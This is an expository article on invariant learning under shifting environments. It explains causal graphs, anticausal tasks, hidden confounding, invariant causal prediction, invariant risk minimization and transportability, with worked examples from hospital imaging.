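# Invariant Learning under Anticausal Structure and Hidden Confounding

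## Prediction across environments and the causal graphs behind it

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods for making predictions in settings that supplied no training data. The training data come from several environments (hospitals, countries, years), each with its own joint distribution of the input features X and the label Y to be predicted. An invariant method keeps the relations between features and label that hold in every training environment and discards the others, in the hope that the relations it keeps will also hold in new environments. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on why the features and label are related, which researchers usually represent with a causal graph.

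The usual alternative is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the data from all environments and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. ERM does not distinguish a relation that holds in every environment from one that is only strong in the pooled sample.

### A pneumonia detector in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays and then tested them on hospitals outside the training data. They had 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH together reached an AUC of 0.931 on fresh images from those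 two and 0.815 in Indiana. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Much of that 0.931 reflected differences between hospitals rather than signs of disease in the lungs. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same joint test set. A separate network correctly identified the hospital from the X-ray for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame, though most regions of the image were enough on their own. Within a single hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). The drop in Indiana is therefore largely due to the inflated score on the joint test set. The pooled network did no worse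 in Indiana than networks trained at one hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 there.

In a cleaner test, the team built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had just 39 positive cases, so the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. It is therefore less certain that the imbalance harmed performance in Indiana than that the gain on the training hospitals did not carry over to Indiana.

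Larger models have not solved the problem. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue slides for reuse in many diagnostic tasks. In nine of the ten, the 50 images that a model placed nearest to a given image shared its medical center more often than its cancer type. When a nearest-neighbor classifier got the cancer type wrong, the misleading neighbors came disproportionately from the patient's own center. For one model, the closest misleading neighbor came from that center in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later comparison of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues found none fully robust, although models with more training data tended to do better.

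### Graphs, interventions and the independences they imply

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A directly affects B, with no cycles. Each variable also has an equation that computes it from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations. Examples include a new scanner, a change of staining fluid, and a laboratory experiment that holds a variable at a fixed value. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) treats every environment as the result of some intervention on one shared set of equations. The vague question of how different a new hospital may be then becomes a more precise question about which equations may change.

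Their smallest example has two features:

- X₁ ← Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- Y ← X₁ + Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- X₂ ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

The graph is X₁ → Y → X₂. Suppose the two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A least-squares predictor on both features gives X₁ weight 1/(σ²+1) and X₂ weight σ²/(σ²+1), or about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. ERM relies mostly on X₂ because it is a nearly clean copy of the label. If a new environment sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y, the predictor's error becomes huge. A regression on X₁ alone predicts less well in training, but its weight is 1 in every environment and it still works when X₂ changes this way.

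A graph implies statistical independences, so data can contradict it. Under the causal Markov assumption, a variable is independent of all its non-descendants once the values of its parents are known. In practice, people find these independences by tracing paths in the graph. Two variables can be associated only if an open path connects them, and three small patterns determine whether a path is open.

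In a chain A → B → C, the ends are associated, and conditioning on B (looking only at cases with the same value of B) removes the association. The same holds for a fork A ← B → C, where B is a confounder, a common cause of A and C. In a collider A → B ← C, the ends are independent, but conditioning on B, or on an effect of B, makes them dependent. Suppose a ward admits people for pneumonia or for a broken hip, and the two are unrelated in the town. Nearly all patients on the ward without a broken hip will have pneumonia. Selecting the data on admission, a common effect of the two conditions, therefore makes them associated even though neither causes the other.

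The graph can also include the environment as a node E, with arrows to the variables whose equations change. Suppose the environments in the example differ only in how X₂ arises, so that E → X₂. The only path from E to the label Y is then E → X₂ ← Y, where X₂ is a collider. A predictor that uses X₁ alone leaves this path closed, so the probability of the label given X₁ is the same in every environment. Adding X₂ to the predictor conditions on the collider and opens the path, so the probability of the label given both X₁ and X₂ can differ between environments.

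### Three things that can stay the same

A representation φ(X) is any function of the features on which the final predictor is built. It may be a subset of columns in a table or the last hidden layer of a network. Write ⊥ for "is independent of" and a vertical bar for "given". Researchers have asked three different things of a representation under the name of invariance:

| Invariance | In symbols | In a hospital |
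|---|---|---|
| Label-given-representation | Y ⊥ E \| φ(X) | Patients with the same representation have the same chance of pneumonia in every hospital |
| Representation-given-label | φ(X) ⊥ E \| Y | Pneumonia patients look alike across hospitals after the mapping φ, and so do healthy ones |
| Marginal | φ(X) ⊥ E | The whole patient population looks the same in every hospital, whatever the share of sick people |

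Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, found that different families of methods demand different kinds of invariance and noted that these demands often contradict one another. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, also call them incompatible. Both papers match each kind of invariance to a different causal graph.

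Suppose a sign on the X-ray appears in 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of healthy ones in every hospital, so that representation-given-label invariance holds exactly. At Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, the sign appears in about 34% of all patients, and a patient who has it has pneumonia with probability 0.81. At NIH, where the rate is 1.2%, the sign appears in about 11% of all patients, and the probability is 0.09. The other two invariances both fail badly, even though the sign is good medical evidence.

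The conflict does not depend on those numbers. Take a yes-or-no label whose frequency differs between environments. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the label given the representation are the label's overall odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

P(Y=1 | φ) / P(Y=0 | φ) = [P(φ | Y=1) / P(φ | Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

Representation-given-label invariance fixes the first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio. The second factor changes with the environment, so the left side must change too, unless the likelihood ratio is always zero or infinite, in which case φ identifies the label without error. Combining representation-given-label with marginal invariance forces the two classes to have the same distribution of φ, so the representation carries no information about the label. Combining label-given-representation with marginal invariance would fix the joint distribution of φ(X) and Y, and therefore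 the label's frequency, which contradicts the assumption that this frequency varies across environments. If disease rates differ between hospitals, an informative representation can therefore satisfy at most one of the three invariances, unless it predicts the label perfectly.

Two methods that appear throughout the literature aim for invariance of the label given the representation. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP), which tests which subsets of the features predict the label in the same way in every environment and keeps the features common to all subsets that pass. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, learns a representation on which the same predictor has the lowest risk in every training environment.

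### Two meanings of "anticausal"

The distinction between causal and anticausal prediction goes back to Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They considered two variables, a cause and an effect, with no hidden confounder, and asked what changes when the cause is predicted from the effect. Their standard example is handwriting. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention drives the hand movements that produce the image, so the label causes the pixels that a classifier uses to predict it.

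Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each value of the cause occurs. If one of them changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change with it. When the features are the cause, the mechanism is P(Y|X), which should stay the same when P(X) changes (covariate shift). When the label is the cause, the mechanism is P(X|Y), which can stay the same when the label frequency changes (label shift). But P(Y|X) then depends on both the mechanism and P(Y), so it changes whenever P(Y) does, as it did for the X-ray sign in the calculation above. Schölkopf and colleagues offered these ideas as a source of insight and proved no theorems, and one still has to argue for the independence of mechanism and cause in each application.

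Later authors use "anti-causal" in two senses. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses it to describe one feature among several. For example, an image has an animal's shape X₁, which is a cause of the label Y, and a background color X₂, which is an effect of the label. The graph is X₁ → Y → X₂, as before, and X₂ is the anti-causal feature. A stable predictor exists because it can use X₁.

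Wang and Veitch, like Schölkopf and colleagues, apply the word "anticausal" to a whole task. Their example is a deep-learning model that screened for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels in the eye, at 11 clinics in Thailand. The disease affects the photograph of the retina, as do the room's lighting, wear on the camera and dilating eye drops. Nothing in the photograph causes the disease. In such an anticausal problem, no features cause the label, so a model that followed the advice to predict from the label's causes would have no features to use.

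It is not always obvious whether a task is causal or anticausal. The paper by Arjovsky and colleagues ends with a dialogue between two students who disagree about this. One repeats the anticausal argument about handwritten digits. The other replies that people labeled most image datasets by looking at the images, so the arrow runs from pixels to label and the task is causal. An X-ray paired with a biopsy result would be different, because nobody derived the label from the image.

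The pneumonia task can be read as causal or anticausal, depending on what Y means. Pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, so the task is anticausal if Y means the disease. But Zech and colleagues took their labels from reports that radiologists wrote after looking at the X-rays. If Y means "the report mentions pneumonia", the image is a cause of Y. The labeling also differed between hospitals, since the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports marked cases as positive more readily than the procedures behind the other two datasets. This difference adds an arrow from E directly to Y, and a predictor is vulnerable to it whichever way the arrow between image and label points.

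### Two places for a hidden confounder

"Confounding" is similarly ambiguous. A hidden confounder U is an unobserved common cause of two variables, and it matters a great deal which two variables it affects.

A hidden confounder may influence both the label and a spurious feature. In a graph from Ahuja and colleagues, an unobserved variable influences both the animal's label and the background color, while the shape causes the label as before. Wang and Veitch base their framework on a version of this graph. They define a spurious factor Z as one that causes the features and is statistically associated with the label but does not cause it. In the retinopathy example, staff might leave the room light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, and brightness would then be correlated with disease. U is the common cause of Z and the label Y, and its distribution differs from clinic to clinic.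 Their definition also rules out any confounding between the label and the part of the features that Z does not affect.

U may also confound the label and its own causes, a case that Wang and Veitch exclude. Let a hidden variable U have variance 1, let X₁ be U plus noise whose variance s differs across environments, and let Y be X₁ + U. The causal effect of X₁ on Y is exactly 1 in every environment, but a regression of Y on X₁ finds a slope of 1 + 1/(1+s), which is 1.5 where s = 1 and 1.2 where s = 4. The slope changes because the predictor conditions on X₁, a collider on the path E → X₁ ← U → Y, which makes the relation between the label and one of its true causes depend on the environment. If U confounds only the label and the background, no such path runs through X₁, and the label's relation to the shape stays the same as long as the environments change only how the background arises.

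Peters and colleagues mostly set aside hidden confounders of the label. Their basic assumption requires the noise in the label's equation to be independent of the label's causes, which a confounder in the second position violates. They also require that no environment intervene on the label or on a hidden confounder. Arjovsky and colleagues include a hidden variable in their synthetic tests that can act on the cause, the label and the effect at once. They describe it as a form of model misspecification, meaning a departure from the setting the method was designed for.

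Papers in this field can therefore appear to contradict each other when they are about different graphs. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for certain linear and polynomial models and with enough environments, IRM gets close to the right predictor in the presence of "confounders" and "anti-causal variables", whereas ERM still uses the background even with unlimited data. This result is compatible with the handwriting example, where P(Y|X) shifts with every change in label frequency, because the theorem concerns data in which some feature keeps a stable relation to the label, and the handwriting example has no feature upstream of the label. The guarantee also covers a hidden variable that links the label to the background, but not if that variable also affects the animal's shape.

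## Why the guarantees assume one causal graph for all environments

Papers on invariant learning assume different causal graphs, but most assume that their graph applies to every environment. Their guarantees require a rule for what may change in unseen environments, and a shared graph is the usual way to state that rule.

Without a rule limiting how environments can differ, no predictor can be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. Suppose a predictor of a yes-or-no label is wrong 5% of the time in training. In an environment with the same features and every label reversed, it is wrong 95% of the time. The same reversal works against any predictor, so if every environment is possible, every predictor has a worst-case error of at least 50%. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) also starts from the premise that nobody can guarantee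 anything about a target environment that may differ arbitrarily from the training data.

A guarantee covers a stated set of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over a large set of possible environments, not just the training ones. In their example X₁ → Y → X₂, this set includes every possible replacement of the equations for X₁ and X₂. The equation for the label Y keeps its form, and its noise variance can change only up to a fixed maximum. Under these conditions, Ŷ = X₁ is the only linear predictor with finite worst-case error. Without the limit on the noise variance, its worst-case error would also be infinite.

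Different rules about how environments may differ would favor a different predictor. Suppose the equation for X₂ never changes, and environments differ only in X₁ and in the noise of the label. X₂ is the label plus noise of variance 1, so using X₂ as the prediction gives an average squared error of 1 in every environment. Using X₁ gives an error of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. X₂, an effect of the label, would then be the safer feature to use.

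### What a common graph contains

A causal graph is a compact way to write such rules down. For X₁ → Y → X₂, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on the variable's parents:

P(x₁, y, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(y | x₁) × P(x₂ | y)

The whole guarantee is that the probability of the label given X₁ is the same in every environment, seen or unseen. It follows from assuming that environments may change the first and last factors in any way but must leave the middle one unchanged. Peters and colleagues prove that in a linear model, the label has the same relation to its direct causes in every environment, assuming little more than that no environment intervenes on the label.

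The phrase "a common graph" covers several assumptions. The arrows are the same in every environment, so a feature that causes the label in one hospital is not an effect of it in another. Anything assumed to be stable has a mechanism that does not change across environments. Only mechanisms specified in advance can change, such as the equation for X₂.

Papers differ in how much they assume stays the same across environments. Peters and colleagues allow the arrows among the other variables to differ between environments, provided that the label's distribution given its causes stays the same. Wang and Veitch allow only the distribution of the hidden common cause U to differ. Everything else, including how disease and lighting together produce a photograph, must stay fixed.

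A causal graph lets a researcher derive the stable relations from judgments about individual mechanisms. Without a graph, the researcher could still assume that P(Y|X₁) never changes, but that assumption would be hard to justify. With 20 features, there are also more than a million subsets about which one might make a similar assumption, far more than the number of mechanisms to judge in a graph.

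### One set of data and two correct predictions

A small example shows why the arrows in the causal graph matter. A hospital records whether a patient's scan shows a mark (X=1) and whether the patient has the label (Y=1). Half the training patients have the label. The mark appears in 80% of patients with the label and 20% of those without it, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

In a new hospital, the mark appears on only 26% of scans, and nobody has labeled any of them. What is the chance that a patient with the mark has the label?

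If Y is a radiologist's verdict, so that X causes Y, and only P(X) has changed, then P(Y=1 | X=1) is still 0.8. If Y is the disease, so that Y causes X, and only the disease rate has changed, then 0.8 × P(Y=1) + 0.2 × P(Y=0) must equal 0.26, the share of patients with the mark. The disease rate has therefore fallen to 0.1. Patients with both the disease and the mark are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the total, so P(Y=1 | X=1) is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31.

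| Graph | What changed | New P(Y=1) | New P(Y=1 given X=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | How often the mark occurs | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Y → X | How common the disease is | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Y → X | How the disease produces the mark | 0.50 | 0.96 |

In the last row, the disease rate stays at 0.5, but a new scanner shows the mark in 50% of sick patients and 2% of healthy ones. The mark again appears in 26% of all patients. So knowing the direction of the arrow isn't enough, and one must also know which mechanism changed.

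The training distribution and the new frequency of the mark are identical in all three rows. More training data of the same kind would not help tell the graphs apart, since neither graph implies an independence between X and Y that could be tested. No single predictor is best in every case. Following the mark is wrong for 20% of patients in both the first and second rows, while always predicting "no label" is wrong for 36% in the first row and 10% in the second.

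The same ambiguity arises when people apply the results of an experiment elsewhere. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles and a population in New York that is older on average. Suppose the treatment helps 30% of younger people and 60% of older people, and older people make up 30% of Los Angeles and 50% of New York. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the treatment helps 39% of people in Los Angeles and 45% in New York.

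Now suppose that nobody recorded age, only language proficiency, which is correlated with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. Proficiency has a different distribution in New York. The Los Angeles figure of 39% needs correcting if New Yorkers are older, but not if they are the same age and learned languages earlier in life. We cannot tell which explanation is correct from data on treatment, outcome and proficiency alone. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that "transportability is a causal, not statistical notion".

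### What several training environments add

Labeled data from the second hospital would show which relation stayed stable there. If 80% of its patients with the mark have the label, P(Y|X) stayed the same while P(X) changed. If only 31% do, and P(X|Y) still has its old values of 0.8 and 0.2, then P(X|Y) is the stable relation. Invariant methods rely on comparisons like this. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of cow photographs show green pasture in one country and 90% do in another. The difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass is unreliable.

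Such comparisons are informative only if the environments differ. Peters and colleagues point out that if all environments are identical and the features and label are jointly Gaussian, every subset of the features passes the invariance test, including the empty one. ICP keeps only the features that appear in every passing subset, so it returns none. This avoids a false discovery but gives no usable predictor.

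Training environments can differ greatly without revealing what will change in the next one. Suppose ten hospitals use the same model of scanner and differ only in how many of their patients are sick. P(X|Y) is the same in all ten, and any test will confirm this. An eleventh hospital with another scanner may have a completely different P(X|Y), and data from a hundred more hospitals with the old scanner would not have helped predict the change. Extending the observed stability to the new hospital requires assuming that the relevant mechanism is unchanged there. Arjovsky and colleagues accordingly claim only that stable correlations should carry over to new environments under certain conditions.

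In practice, the training data often do not narrow the candidates to one. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with skin cancer, where the features include causes of the disease and two groups of symptoms. The training and target populations have different skin tones, which changes how the first group of symptoms appears. Nobody knows whether the second group changes too. Using the causes alone is safe. Adding the second group of symptoms might improve predictions or break the invariance.

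A few labeled patients from the target population can resolve this, if the candidates differ enough in accuracy there. Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that, with M candidates and n labeled target examples, a gap in target error on the order of log(M)/n is enough to exploit the best candidate, provided that training data is plentiful and the shift in the features is limited. No algorithm can reliably do so with smaller gaps. This result is more modest than a guarantee about unseen environments, because it concerns one target where labels have already been collected.

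### Selection diagrams and transportability

A shared graph with a list of changes is a special case of what Pearl and Bareinboim call a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes labeled S. These nodes work like the environment node E. An arrow from an S-node to a variable means that the variable's equation, or the noise in it, may differ between two environments.

Leaving an S-node off a variable is a stronger claim than adding one, because it means that the two environments share that variable's mechanism. Every conclusion about the new environment rests on such claims. If every variable has an S-node, the environments share no mechanism and nothing learned in one transfers to the other.

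P(Y|X) is the same in both environments if conditioning on X blocks every path from the S-nodes to Y. In the first row of the table, the diagram is S → X → Y, and conditioning on X blocks the only path. In the second row, the diagram is S → Y → X, where S points directly to the label Y, so P(Y|X) may change.

But a relation can change and still be computable, and the broader term "transportable" covers this case. Pearl and Bareinboim define it for the effects of interventions. An effect is transportable if the data from the original population, together with observations from the new one, determine it uniquely in every model that fits the diagram. Predictions can be transportable in the same sense. In the second row, P(X|Y) stays the same, so the new hospital's 26% is enough to calculate its disease rate and, from that, the answer of 0.31. A method that searches only for a constant P(Y|X)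 would miss this answer, even though correcting for label frequencies is an established technique.

A causal effect is transportable if the three rules of the do-calculus (an algebra for probabilities under intervention) allow us to rewrite it using only terms available from one population or the other. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes this criterion as both sufficient and necessary, so if no such rewriting exists, the effect is not transportable without further assumptions. Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a graphical criterion that works for any selection diagram.

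All of this takes the diagram as given. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is more demanding than knowing the graph of either one. They note that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They consider it an advantage of the diagrams that critics can see and attack the assumptions.

### When the arrows themselves differ

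A single graph can usually represent environments that differ in whether an arrow exists. For example, an experimenter who sets X₂ to a million cuts the arrow from Y to X₂ in that environment. The shared graph can keep the arrow and add an S-node on X₂, which marks that the equation for X₂ may differ between environments, including by not depending on Y.

An arrow that reverses between environments is a bigger problem. Suppose some hospitals take their labels from radiologists' reports, so that the scan causes the label, and others take them from laboratory tests for the disease, so that the disease causes the mark. P(Y|X) can then be stable among the first kind of hospital and P(X|Y) among the second, but neither is stable across all of them. A method that requires one of them to be stable may therefore discard the mark, even though it is informative everywhere. The problem is worse if all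 the training hospitals are of the first kind, because the method then finds P(Y|X) perfectly stable and may predict a probability of 80% in a hospital of the second kind where the true probability is 31%.

Drawing both arrows in one graph would create a cycle, which the theory excludes. Pearl and Bareinboim mention reversed arrows in a footnote and leave them out of their analysis. Jalaldoust and colleagues define selection diagrams so that each environment can have its own graph, but someone has to specify each one. A simpler option is to separate the two kinds of hospital and claim a guarantee only within each kind. If the reversal affects only variables other than the label and its causes, the result of Peters and colleagues still holds.

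### Bounding the risk when the target is not identified

The diagram and the data often don't determine the answer, and hidden confounding is a common reason. In an example from *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025), the source and target environments share the mechanism that produces Y from X and the unobserved variables, but P(Y=1 | X=1) is about 0.06 in the source and 0.34 in the target because an unobserved variable also affects X.

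In such cases it may still be possible to bound a predictor's error in the target environment, which Jalaldoust and colleagues call partial transportability. They consider every combination of models that reproduces the training data and is consistent with the diagram, and find the one in which the predictor has the highest error there. That error is a tight upper bound, meaning that no smaller bound would be valid under the same assumptions.

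In the hospital example, suppose the disease causes the mark, the disease rate can take any value, and there is no data from the new hospital. P(Y=1 | X=1) could then take almost any value. But a rule that predicts disease exactly when the mark is present is wrong for 20% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, so its error is 20% at any disease rate. If the scanner can also change, the 20% error is no longer guaranteed.

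With a hidden confounder, the calculation needs a computer for large problems. If X and Y are both yes-or-no variables, Y can respond to X in only four ways. It can always be 0, always be 1, equal X, or be the opposite of X. Every case has one of these four response types and one of two values of X, so a model amounts to eight probabilities that sum to 1. Confounding appears as a correlation between the response type and X. If the target and a source share the mechanism of Y, the four types must have the same overall frequencies in both. Finding the worst case is then a linear optimization problem. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the table of probabilities with neural networks, which share parameters wherever the diagram implies a shared mechanism.

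One of their simulations also shows why a causal diagram can be more useful than a general preference for predicting from the label's causes. The label depends on ten causes and some hidden noise. A feature W measures that noise almost exactly in training but is random in the target environment. Another feature, Z, is an effect of the label and matches it at least 90% of the time, through a mechanism that is the same in every environment.

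| Predictor uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The predictor that uses only the causes is stable, as the theory implies, but Z is much better, and its error rate cannot exceed 10% however the causes and W change. This depends on knowing that the mechanism of Z is the same in the target. Someone who saw only the source columns would favor the first predictor, which fails.

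Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the bounds to train predictors, with a procedure called causal robust optimization (CRO). It starts with a random classifier, finds the worst target environment that the diagram permits, generates data from it, and retrains the classifier to minimize its worst error over all the environments generated so far. They tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the first generated environment, green was almost perfectly linked to one label, so the classifier learned to use color. The next environment had the opposite link, and after retraining on both, the classifier relied on the digit's shape.

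CRO's worst-case error was about 25%, the best possible on this task. ERM's was about 95% and IRM's about 65%, both worse than guessing. These errors are much higher than those usually published for the same methods because the procedure searches for the most harmful environment that the diagram allows, instead of testing on one held-out environment. Jalaldoust and colleagues also caution that the comparison isn't direct, since only CRO had access to the diagram and therefore to the information that color was what might change. They acknowledge that such a diagram is difficult to write down for most images and text.

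## The case for a single predictor built on the causes of the label

When many mechanisms may change and nobody knows which, one strategy is to train a single predictor on the label's direct causes and use it in every environment. If no environment alters the equation that produces the label, P(Y | direct causes of Y) is the same in all of them, whatever happens to the other variables. Users therefore don't need to predict which mechanisms will change or have any data from the new environment.

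Ahuja and colleagues also prove that this predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error under two assumptions. The first is that the label's mean and variance, given its causes, are the same in every environment. If that variance is ξ², predicting the mean label given the causes gives an average squared error of ξ² in every environment. The second assumption is that in at least one possible environment, the other features carry no further information about the label once the causes are known. No predictor can have an error below ξ² in that environment, so none can have a worst-case error below ξ².

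The second assumption is questionable. In the simulation by Jalaldoust and colleagues, predicting from an effect of the label gave a 4% error, while predicting from the causes gave 20%. Under the diagram, no environment could make that effect uninformative. The case for using only the causes is therefore strongest when there is no good reason to trust any particular effect of the label.

The predictor also needs all the direct causes of the label. Suppose a drug's dose determines its concentration in the blood, which determines whether the patient recovers. If one hospital gives the drug as a tablet and another injects it, the same dose leads to different concentrations and different recovery rates, but the recovery rate at a given concentration stays the same. Peters and colleagues note more generally that predictions from indirect causes, or from only some of the direct ones, may not be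 invariant.

### Invariant causal prediction, step by step

Usually nobody knows which features are the direct causes. ICP turns the argument around and uses invariance to find them:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, regress the label on that subset. Test whether the coefficients are the same, and the residuals (the regression's errors) equally distributed, in every environment.
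2. Discard each subset that fails the test at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
3. Report the features that belong to every remaining subset.
4. For each coefficient, combine the confidence intervals from all the remaining subsets.

Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test for linear models. The first fits the regression on all environments but one and checks whether its errors in the omitted environment are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments.

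The graph X₁ → Y → X₂ shows what these steps produce. Let the label Y be X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and let X₂ be the label plus noise. Two environments can differ in the variance of X₁ (1 in one, 4 in the other), in the noise of X₂ (variance 1 and 3), or in both. With unlimited data, the tests come out as follows:

| Subset | Only X₁ changes | Only the noise of X₂ changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
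| No features | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| X₁ | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| X₂ | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| X₁ and X₂ | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| ICP reports | X₁ | Nothing | X₁ |

In the first column, the full set passes because the mechanism that produces X₂ from the label did not change. Intersecting the two passing subsets still removes X₂. In the second column, the label has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty subset passes and the intersection of all passing subsets is empty. Intervening on an effect of the label can therefore rule out that feature as a cause without identifying the actual causes.

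ICP's coverage guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every feature it reports is a true direct cause. The set of true causes is invariant, so the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. When the test accepts this set, every reported feature must be a true cause, because ICP reports only features that belong to every accepted subset. The number of tests doesn't weaken the guarantee, since only the test of the true set has to be correct. The combined confidence intervals contain the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

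In the gene-knockout data that Peters and colleagues analyze, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the knockout experiments than in ordinary samples, so the empty subset fails. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant. ICP therefore returns YPL273W, unless some other subset without that gene also passes, in which case it returns nothing.

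The guarantee protects against selecting false causes, but ICP may still miss true ones. For linear Gaussian models without hidden variables, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds every direct cause if each feature has a separate intervention, or if one environment changes the noise of all the features. Fewer interventions often suffice, and in some graphs a single intervention on the right cause almost always reveals all the direct causes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that ICP can identify.

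ICP also doesn't require knowing what differs between the environments. A researcher can split one dataset into artificial environments, as long as the label doesn't affect the variable used for the split. In a study of disease, a researcher could split by year of birth but not by a symptom, because the disease affects the symptom and the split itself could then change the relation between the disease and its causes.

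### From subsets of columns to learned representations

ICP needs columns that could plausibly be causes. The shape of an animal may cause a person to label a photograph "cow", but no single pixel is the shape, and there are too many subsets of pixels to search. ICP can also fail with only two columns. In the original example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in the label has a different variance in each environment. The residuals from regressing the label on X₁ therefore also differ across environments, so ICP rejects every subset, including the correct one.

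Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only that the best prediction rule be the same across environments, even if the residuals differ. In their example, let s be the variance of both X₁ and the label's noise. Regressing the label on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 at any s. Regressing it on X₂ alone gives 2s/(2s+1), which is 0.67 at s = 1 and 0.89 at s = 4.

The difference X₂ − X₁ is the sum of the label's noise, which has variance s, and the noise of X₂, which has variance 1. The regression on both features therefore predicts the label as X₁ plus a fraction s/(s+1) of that difference. This gives a weight of 1/(s+1) on X₁ and s/(s+1) on X₂, or (0.5, 0.5) at s = 1 and (0.2, 0.8) at s = 4. This regression is more accurate than the regression on X₁ alone in each environment, with a squared error of 0.5 instead of 1 in the first and 0.8 instead of 4 in the second. But only the regression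 on X₁ alone has the same coefficients in both environments.

IRM extends this comparison to learned representations. It splits the predictor into a representation φ and a final classifier w that acts on it. (Arjovsky and colleagues call w a classifier even when it predicts a number.) With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the problem is:

minimize over φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ)

subject to: w minimizes R_e(w̄ ∘ φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e

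The problem has two levels because each constraint is itself an optimization problem. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the constraint means that the average label for a given value of φ is the same in every environment where that value occurs. The average determines the distribution of a yes-or-no label, so for such labels the constraint is label-given-representation invariance. A representation that discards everything may also satisfy the constraint, which is why the problem minimizes the loss as well.

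*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes this two-level problem as generally infeasible. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a version they call IRMv1, which is suitable for training neural networks:

minimize over φ: Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ × ‖∇_w R_e(w·φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Here φ outputs the prediction, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient is zero in an environment if multiplying all the predictions by a slightly different number would not reduce the loss there. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the loss.

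The penalty picks out the right answer in the example. Write the prediction as aX₁ + bX₂. The gradient is zero in an environment with variance s exactly when

s × (a + 2b − a² − 2ab − 2b²) = b²

The weights (0.5, 0.5) satisfy this equation at s = 1 but not at s = 4, where multiplying the predictions by 1.14 would lower the error. For the equation to hold at two different values of s, both sides must be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. Always predicting zero satisfies the equation but has a larger error, so two environments are enough here to identify the solution, which is to predict with X₁ alone.

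Arjovsky and colleagues contrast this with a common approach to robustness, minimizing the largest loss among the training environments. They show that this approach amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the training losses, so it also puts a large weight on X₂ when the training variances are high. In their example, with training variances of 10 and 20, the resulting predictor works well for variances between those values, while the IRM solution works for any variance.

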